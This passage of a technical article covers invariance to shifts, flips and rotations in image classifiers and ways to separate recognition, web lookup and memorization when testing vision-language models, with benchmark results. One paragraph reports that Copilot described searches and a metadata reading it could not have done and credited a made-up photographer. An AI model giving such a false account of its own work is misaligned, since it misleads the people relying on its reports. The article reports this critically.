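With the strongest blur Zhang tried on ImageNet, ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted copies of a picture the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring removes detail. Labels changed less often under small rotations and changes of scale too. In a smaller network, an even wider blur added only 12.3% to the time per picture.

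The blur is only a partial fix. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that shifting a picture by one pixel still changed the label up to 20% of the time when the picture was unlike the training pictures. They attribute this to the steps that discard weak responses, which can make a network sensitive to shifts again even after a blur.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) changes which responses the network skips. The network keeps whichever half is stronger, instead of always keeping the first, third, fifth and so on. A shift then leaves the answer unchanged if the pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, but real camera movements and crops bring in new pixels. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a later network with a similar guarantee, on realistic one-pixel shifts. Its nearest match stayed the same under every such shift for 89.8% of pictures, compared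 with 62.4% for DINOv2. However, AFC was less accurate, at 74.9% compared with DINOv2's 84.1%.

### Networks that turn and flip with the picture

A filter that detects an ear pointing left may miss one pointing right, so a standard network has to learn a second filter for a flipped dog. Cohen and Welling avoid this by applying each filter in eight versions, which are the four quarter turns, each plain and mirrored. Flipping the picture mirrors the eight resulting maps and swaps them in pairs without losing information, so later layers can still detect whether the ear and the eye have the right orientation relative to each other. Near the end, the network takes the strongest response across the versions, so its answer no longer depends on which way the picture was turned.

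This last step works better when it comes late. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, a version with only the four quarter turns cut the error rate from 5.03% to 2.28%. When Cohen and Welling took the strongest response after every layer, the error rate was 3.21%, because this discarded information about relative orientations too early.

On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the eight-version network had an error rate of 6.46%, compared with 9.45% for the standard network. With augmentation, the error rates were 4.94% and 5.61%. The eight-version network's advantage shrank from 3 percentage points to less than 1, so the benefits of its design and of augmentation partly overlapped.

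The two networks had about the same number of weights, but the new one needed more computation. In the first stage, the standard network used 32 filters and the new one used 11. Each of those 11 was applied in eight versions, which produced 88 maps. A layer that turns 88 maps into 88 needs about 7.6 times as many multiplications as one that turns 32 into 32.

Newer designs save computation instead. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) builds flips into three kinds of network, using about half the usual weights and computation. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) adds quarter turns. It sorts a vision transformer's features by how they change when the picture is turned or flipped, then combines only features of the same kind, so the network can skip most of its multiplications. The table shows results for ImageNet classifiers that were not trained on quarter turns.

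| Network | Unedited accuracy | Change under random quarter turns | Operations per picture (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT-H | 84.6% | −12.6 points | 168 |
| Invariant version | 84.7% | 0.0 points | 104 |
| Symmetry in the first half only | 85.0% | −13.4 points | 102 |

The invariant version did 38% less computation but ran only about 15% faster on the researchers' hardware. The third network drops the symmetry halfway through, so it can use the fact that ImageNet photographs are upright. That made it slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures, but it did no better than the standard network on turned ones.

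These guarantees cover exact flips and quarter turns, but not a 10-degree skew, a zoom or a crop. They can also cause errors when a turn or flip changes the right answer, as it can with digits and hands.

### Turning the picture upright first

A program can also undo a rotation before the picture reaches the classifier. Singhal and colleagues do this without retraining any model. Their program makes eight versions of the picture, rotated 45 degrees apart, and passes only the one that looks most like an ordinary photograph to the classifier. It chooses that version using two existing models. CLIP, which was trained on pictures with text, measures how clearly each version resembles a known category. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, estimates the noise added to each version, and its estimate is more accurate when the picture resembles those it was trained on.

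The program chooses from roughly the same eight versions whichever way up the picture is, so it should choose the same one each time. It can still consistently choose the wrong one, for example if an upside-down 9 looks like a typical 6.

| Classifier | Upright, before | Upright, after | Rotated, before | Rotated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% |
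| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The method lowers accuracy on pictures that were already upright, because the program sometimes turns them. It raises the ViT's accuracy by 12.4 points on randomly rotated pictures and lowers it by 6.7 points on upright ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 35% of the incoming pictures are randomly rotated. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. Checking first whether a picture needs turning would reduce the loss. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues could tell upright pictures from others with 95% accuracy.

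The computation needed grows with the number of versions to score. Eight rotations are manageable, but a search over several continuous settings typically takes 50 to 100 evaluations. The search cannot restore what a crop removed. In principle it could straighten a skew, though Singhal and colleagues did not test that.

### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss make sure that the network receives the same pixels before and after a small shift. For a picture 224 pixels a side and a crop 140 pixels a side, their algorithm works like this:

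1. Score every possible crop with a fixed rule that uses only the pixels inside it. There are 85 × 85 = 7,225 crops.
2. Discard any crop at the edge of this range, and any that does not score higher than its eight neighbours.
3. Pick the highest-scoring crop that remains.
4. Give only that crop to the network.

One scoring rule for choosing a crop multiplies each pixel by a random number, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after a division. The random numbers are the same for every crop and every picture. The rule only has to choose the same crop after the picture shifts, so it can work even though its scores are useless for finding a dog. After a one-pixel shift, most of the original crops still exist one pixel further along, with the same pixels and therefore the same scores. If the winning crop is among them and no new crop beats it, the network receives an identical input and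 gives an identical output. Using new random numbers for each picture would prevent this, because the same crop would get a different score each time.

The method can fail when the winning crop is near the edge, where the shift may remove it. Counting the crops gives a lower limit on how often it succeeds. The original and its one-pixel shifts contain 87 × 87 different crops between them, and 83 × 83 of these appear in every version. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that all versions share it is (83 ÷ 87)², or 91%. For a picture of n pixels a side, a crop of k pixels and shifts of up to d pixels:

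chance of the same crop ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2d) ÷ (n − k + 1 + 2d))²

DINOv2's measured results were better than this limit because the network often gives the same output for two different crops. The second scoring rule in the table gives higher scores to regions that are brighter in the middle than around the outside.

| Measure | DINOv2 alone | Random rule | Bright-centre rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nearest match under every one-pixel shift | 62.4% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
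| Same label under every one-pixel shift | 93.5% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Same nearest match under shifts of up to 9 pixels | 26.9% | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 82.7% | 82.4% |

The increase from 62% to 95% matters most to someone who uses the embeddings, for example to search for similar pictures. For someone who needs only the labels, they become about 5 points steadier but about 1.5 points less accurate.

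A larger crop preserves more of the picture but leaves fewer positions to choose from. With crops of 200 pixels a side, the lower limit falls from 91% to 73%. The 140-pixel crop keeps only 39% of the picture's area and could easily cut off a street sign. The method also covers only small shifts by whole pixels, because a skew or a zoom changes the pixels inside every crop.

A fixed rule could deal with flips too, although Shifman and Weiss do not test this. The program would score the picture and its mirror image, and always give the model the one with the higher score. A picture of a dog and its flipped copy would then produce the same input. The rule is only suitable for pictures without text, because street signs would often reach the model backwards.

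### Learned or built-in invariance

Researchers disagree about whether networks need special designs. One side expects networks to learn the invariance from large, varied training collections and augmentation. Nobody knows how to design a network to tolerate every skew, viewpoint and missing corner, but a big enough collection of dog photographs includes examples of them all. A general network can also learn when orientation is useful, as the half-symmetrical network of Nordström and colleagues did.

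Others reply that training rewards correct answers rather than consistent ones, so a network may never learn an invariance that it could learn. Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. When he let training adjust the blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy held steady. A network with a wide fixed blur, trained without shifted pictures, was also more consistent than a standard network trained with them (98.1% against 96.6%), though slightly less accurate on shifted pictures.

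For small shifts, recent evidence favours building invariance into the model over adding training data or making the model larger. The redesigned transformer that Michaeli and Soudry published in 2025 lost almost no accuracy when images were shifted. DINOv2's embeddings were not steady despite its large training collection, and the larger vision-language models in *Same Answer, Different Representations* were no steadier than the smaller ones.

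The evidence on orientation is less decisive. The standard network in *Quick ViTs* lost 12.6 points under quarter turns, but it had not been trained on them, so the result does not show that augmentation would have failed. Both networks were trained only on ImageNet, which is small by current standards. Work on these designs continues. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026), for example, builds rotations and mirror images into a transformer's layers.

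The most direct tests of whether built-in symmetry still helps at larger scale come from physics and chemistry. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how rigid objects interact. Augmentation let the standard networks catch up when data was limited, provided they trained for long enough. For any given amount of computation, though, the networks with built-in symmetry did better. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that this advantage grows with scale in models of the forces between atoms. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) also found that error fell faster with more data when the symmetry was built in. With very little data, however, augmentation sometimes did better, contrary to the usual expectation.

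These results may not carry over to photographs, because photographs have a usual way up, whereas the laws of physics are the same in every direction. Building invariance into a model makes most sense when an edit never changes the answer and the design can handle the edit exactly, as with small shifts or flips of pictures without text. For skews, crops and zooms, training on varied pictures is still the main option.

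### When retraining is impossible

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still send it several edited copies of a picture and compare the answers. Engstrom and colleagues also tried this kind of voting on networks without special training, with mixed results.

| Pictures | Unedited, one answer | Unedited, vote | Worst edit, one answer | Worst edit, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 98.7% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
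| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |

Voting helps only when the model is right on most of the edited copies of a picture. If its errors are independent and it is right on 80% of the copies, a majority vote over five copies will be right 94% of the time. If it is right on only 40% of the copies, that falls to 32%. The extra edits can also reduce accuracy by adding to an existing distortion. For example, a picture already rotated by 30 degrees may end up at 45.

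The copies should therefore use edits that were probably part of the model's training. For the dog on the lawn, a user could send the original picture, a flip, and three mild crops that start a few pixels apart. For the street sign, the user would have to leave out the flip. Singhal and colleagues found that choosing which copies to use also helps. When they generated views of 3D objects from different angles, averaging a classifier's scores over ten random views gave 76.4% accuracy, while using the ten most typical-looking views gave 84.5%.

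Five identical answers deserve more trust than a three-to-two split. A split is a good reason to ask a person. But the model can make the same mistake on all five copies, especially if it has learned to associate lawns with the wrong breed. With a chatbot, some of the disagreement is random. A tester who uses voting should also report the accuracy of single answers, because accuracy after voting depends on both the model and the voting.

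Sending five copies of a picture takes five times as many queries as sending one, but adds little waiting time if they are all sent at once. Sending two copies first, and three more only if the answers differ, uses fewer queries. If the first two agree for 90% of pictures, the average is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3 queries per picture. Crop selection and turning the picture upright need only one query each, because the extra work happens on the user's computer.

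## Telling recognition from lookup and memory

A model may still answer "German shepherd" after a tester has flipped and skewed a photograph of a dog on a lawn until no search engine finds the original. The model may have recognised the breed from the ears and coat, or found a page with the answer by searching the web during the test. It may also have remembered the answer, if its training data included the original photograph with a caption naming the breed.

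Recognition depends on training too, since a model trained without any examples of German shepherds could not name one. But a model that recognises the breed can also name it in a photograph taken after training, where it has no memorised caption to recall.

If a reverse image search finds no match, that is evidence against lookup, but only through the engines the tester tried. It is no evidence against memory, because a developer may have copied the picture into a training set years before it dropped out of an engine's index.

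The choice of question also matters, because a picture of a dog contains evidence of its breed but not the photographer's name. A model can get that name only from lookup, memory or a lucky guess.

### Looking a picture up in words

Lookup can be poor even when a picture is easy to trace. In a 2025 test reported by Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten widely published press photographs. An answer was fully correct only if it named the location, the date and the photographer. Of 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced a fully correct answer. GPT-5 did best, at just over a quarter. A person could have found the same facts fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

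Most of the chatbots searched with a written description of the picture instead. Grok placed the Valencia flood in Venice, Italy, because a man in the photograph wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. The chatbots named the location most often, then the date, then the photographer. That order makes sense if they worked from visible clues, because a photograph of a street often contains clues to its location but none to who took it.

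Such a description usually still fits the picture after a flip or a mild crop, so this kind of search may still work when the picture's fingerprint is broken. The 5% is also little reassurance, because a description makes it much easier to find the name of a dog breed than the name of a photographer.

A tester needs a log of the searches the model made, because the model's own account of how it got its answer may be false. Copilot's account of checking a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar included searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex and a reading of the metadata, but the file was a screenshot and had no metadata. Copilot then credited the picture to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

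### Memory after a flip or a crop

Standard training randomly crops and flips images, so a network trained on one photograph a hundred times learns to give the same label to many versions of it. A flip that prevents a perceptual hash from matching the picture may therefore leave the network's memory of it intact. Skews are less common in training and may disturb that memory more.

This is an inference from how training works. The search benchmarks described below do not test whether a model still remembers a picture after it has been edited, and developers of commercial models disclose little about how they edit their training pictures.

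The closest evidence comes from *MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 311 questions about pictures. Some of the questions originally required a search, but newer models could answer them without one because they recognised people, objects or figures that older models had not. The newer models may have been trained on the pictures, or may just have had more information about the subjects, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

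Familiarity from training can also produce wrong answers. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but misidentified him as one of his predecessors, often Francis. Columbia Journalism Review suggests this happened because far more pictures of the earlier popes are available.

### Four benchmarks that guard against lookup

Researchers who test models with search tools want them to search, but not to get the whole answer from a single reverse image search. Most of their safeguards change which pictures and questions they use rather than altering the pictures.

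*Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VDR-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions built from pictures that contain several objects. Annotators cropped each picture to one object, such as a logo, searched with the crop, and checked that a search with the whole picture would not easily give the object's name. They then extended the question, for example by asking for the city where the logo's owner has its headquarters. The table compares accuracy with no search and with one search using the whole picture, on VDR-Bench and five older benchmarks.

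| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, picture search | Qwen3-VL-30B, no search | Qwen3-VL-30B, picture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 69.7% | 75.3% | 56.3% | 67.7% |
| LiveVQA | 60.3% | 64.3% | 42.7% | 48.3% |
| FVQA | 60.7% | 66.7% | 34.7% | 53.7% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 43.1% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 35.1% |
| MMSearch | 39.8% | 50.3% | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| VDR-Bench | 8.2% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% |

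On the older benchmarks, picture search added about 5 points on average for Gemini and 12 for Qwen, but on VDR-Bench it added less than 2 for either. The guard probably explains some of that difference, but VDR-Bench's questions are also much harder, as the scores without search show. For example, a model that finds the logo's owner can still fail to find the headquarters.

Reverse image search can also trace pictures in VDR-Bench. Gemini scored 16.2% when it could search for cropped parts of the picture as well as for text, and 30.0% when the researchers pushed it to crop and search repeatedly. Some newer models do this without being pushed. In *SenseNova-MARS*, Chng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to crop a picture, run a reverse image search or search for text.

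MMSearch-Plus, by Tao and colleagues, comes closest to a test with untraceable pictures. Annotators took frames from videos and figures from research papers, and kept those that Google's image search could not find directly. If a commercial model could answer a question without searching, they blurred or masked the important part of the picture, or dropped the question. Tao and colleagues did not publish scores before and after the masking, so its effect is unknown. They reason that pictures Google cannot find are mostly absent from training data too, but this is doubtful because Google does not reliably index the frames inside videos, and a developer may well train on videos and research papers.

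The guard limited picture search but not text search. OpenAI's o3 scored 15.1% with no search, 19.3% with results from picture search, and 37.0% with text search alone. When a picture contained writing, o3 usually read it and searched for the words. Even after the filtering, at least one model could answer 72 of the 311 questions with no search.

*VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 169 questions, each of which takes at least three steps and needs at least two pieces of visual evidence, so naming what is in the first picture is not enough. One question starts from an *Iron Man* poster, moves to another film with one of its actors, and asks who played a character in a scene by a lake. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly after several searches, but it had named both the film, *Oppenheimer*, and the actor, Tom Conti, before its first web search, so the searches only confirmed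 its answer. Even when a log shows that a model searched, the answer may not have come from the search.

*VisSearch-Bench*, by Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), is the most recent of the four benchmarks and has 204 tasks. People and programs checked the tasks and discarded any with shortcuts, such as a web page title that gives away what only a picture should reveal. No model scored above 6.4% without search. On the 34 tasks about telling similar objects apart, all 16 models scored zero without search, while the best systems with search solved 15 of them.

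Wu and colleagues also varied what a searching model could see. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 2.0% without search, 12.3% when it could search only for text, 19.1% when it could also search for pictures but received only written descriptions of the results, and 22.5% when it could see the pictures themselves. Most of the benefit of searching was therefore available from written results alone.

The next table shows the best-scoring general-purpose model on each benchmark.

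| Benchmark | Guard | Model | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDR-Bench | Objects that a search for the whole picture does not easily identify | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 30.0% |
| MMSearch-Plus | Pictures that Google cannot find, some partly masked | o3 | 15.1% | 37.6% |
| VisBrowse-Bench | Questions that need at least two pieces of visual evidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2% | 47.6% |
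| VisSearch-Bench | Tasks checked for shortcuts | Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 26.5% |

These differences measure how much search helps on guarded questions. Researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without a guard to measure the guard's effect, and none of the four benchmarks reports that comparison.

### Familiar objects and unfamiliar shapes

A model can also succeed on an edited picture because the object is so familiar that the edit hardly matters. Qiu and colleagues tested this by showing models two pictures and asking whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half the pairs were rotated copies, so guessing scores 50%.

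| Pictures | Rotation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Sketches of the same kinds of object | 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Printed English letters | 10 to 90 degrees | 74.3% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten English letters | 10 to 90 degrees | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 10 to 90 degrees | 75.6% | 76.9% |

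The downloadable models did much worse. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 50% on every kind of picture because it nearly always answered "no". Yet when Qiu and colleagues asked the models to name the object in the same photographs and sketches, choosing from seven options, every model was right at least 94% of the time. The models could still recognise turned objects, but many could not judge whether one picture was a turned copy of another.

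Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on identifying an object and capture little of its geometry. The rotation results support this only in part. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on printed English letters than on the 50 scripts, many of them rare, although English letters must have been very common in its training data. Photographs may also be easier to compare because two different photographs usually differ in colour and background, while two characters may differ by a single stroke. Some of the failures came from a bias towards answering "no". After two worked examples, GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of the rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, with hardly any more false matches.

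Changes of size give clearer evidence. The models had to classify a full-size character and a shrunken one as the same or different. All six scored at least 95% on English letters, printed or handwritten, but only 74% to 83% on the 50 scripts. The shrinking was the same in both cases, so the models' tolerance of it depended on what was in the picture.

A high score on zoomed or rotated pictures of dogs may therefore not carry over to pictures of an unfamiliar logo or a rare plant. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about the edits in general should include subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. Familiarity with dogs also differs from memory of a particular dog photograph, and testing for such memory requires new photographs.

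### The precedent for fresh test pictures

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet. Researchers had spent almost a decade choosing classifier designs that scored well on the old test pictures, so the scores might have been specific to those pictures. The team collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions for checking the labels.

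Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. It would be easy to conclude that the classifiers had become fitted to the old pictures, but in that case the newest ones, with the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new set. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and the scores roughly followed a straight line:

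new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with slightly more than one extra point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably just a little harder, and tested this by selecting pictures from the same pool in three ways. All the pictures were correctly labelled, but the workers agreed with some labels more often than others.

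| Selection | Average share of workers who accepted the label | Change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Accepted most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of pictures alone changed accuracy by 14 points. A tester who compares famous web photographs with their own hasty snapshots could therefore find a large gap and wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the famous ones. ImageNetV2 can no longer serve as the fresh set because its pictures and labels have been public for years.

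### Eight conditions

To tell recognition, lookup and memory apart, a tester can compare photographs from the web with new, unpublished ones. Testing each photograph edited and unedited, with search on and off, gives eight conditions.

1. Choose web photographs that were online well before the model's training data ended, and that the search engines find before the edit but not after it.
2. For each one, take a new photograph of the same kind of subject with similar framing and light. Do not put it online.
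3. Show both sets to people who have seen neither. Keep pairs that people find about equally easy.
4. Give both photographs in a pair exactly the same edit. If the web photograph needed a heavy crop to become untraceable, the new one gets that crop too.
5. Ask about every version in a separate conversation, with search off and then with search on, and log each search.

Step 4 prevents a bias in the comparison. If only the web photographs were heavily cropped, accuracy on them would fall for reasons unrelated to memory.

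A model with search turned on may not use it. In MMSearch-Plus, o3 got 23 of the easier questions right when the researchers gave it image-search results, but wrong when it could choose its own tools. In nine of the ten cases they examined, o3 had not run an image search. A tester who wants to know how much lookup could help should add a condition that supplies the search results directly.

In Scott Alexander's informal test, o3 correctly located his unpublished photograph of rocks in Nepal and came close on a Street View image of a plain. The Nepal result is better evidence of recognition, because o3 could in principle have looked up or remembered the Street View image.

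### Reading the results

The accuracies in this table are invented. In every row, the edit itself makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy by 5 points. The rows with search on are for a model that showed the recognition-only pattern with search off.

| Explanation | Search | Web, unedited | Web, edited | New, unedited | New, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | Off | 85% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
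| Memory that the edit removes | Off | 95% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Memory that survives the edit | Off | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Lookup of copies, stopped by the edit | On | 97% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Lookup of copies despite the edit | On | 97% | 92% | 85% | 80% |
| Lookup by description or similar pictures | On | 97% | 93% | 96% | 92% |

With search off, the difference in accuracy between web photographs and new ones estimates the effect of memory. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 95% to 80% on web photographs and from 85% to 80% on new ones. The 10-point gap has closed, so the edit has probably removed the effect of memory, and it has made the pictures only 5 points harder to recognise. A tester who used only web photographs would attribute the full 15-point fall to the pictures being harder to recognise.

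Testing the same pictures with search off and then on isolates the effect of lookup. If accuracy improves only on the unedited web photographs, the edits have stopped the model from finding copies. If it also improves on the edited ones but not on the new ones, the model has found copies that the tester's check missed, perhaps by flipping the picture back. If it improves on the new photographs too, the model must be finding the answer without a copy, for example by searching for "black and tan dog with upright ears".

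The hardest pattern to interpret is a 10-point gap with search off that stays the same after the edit. The model may remember the web photographs even when they are edited, or those photographs may be easier despite the matching. ImageNetV2 shows that picture selection can easily produce a gap of this size.

Photographs that first appeared online after the model's training data ended can serve as a third test group. The model can look these up but cannot remember them. If, with search off, it does about as well on them as on the new photographs, memory is the likelier explanation for the gap. If it does about as well on them as on the older web photographs, those were probably just easier. The tester has to make sure that the later pictures are not reposts of older ones, and developers do not always give an exact end date for their training data.

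The tester can also turn search off and ask the model who took each web photograph. If the picture shows no signature or credit, a correct answer naming a little-known photographer is strong evidence of memory. A wrong answer is only weak evidence against memory, because the model may have memorized the breed from a caption without memorizing the photographer's name.

These comparisons need more pictures than most informal tests use. Web and new photographs are different pictures, so comparing them is less precise than testing one picture before and after an edit. With 100 photographs in each group and accuracies of 95% and 85%, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points. With 400 in each group, it runs from about 6 to 14.
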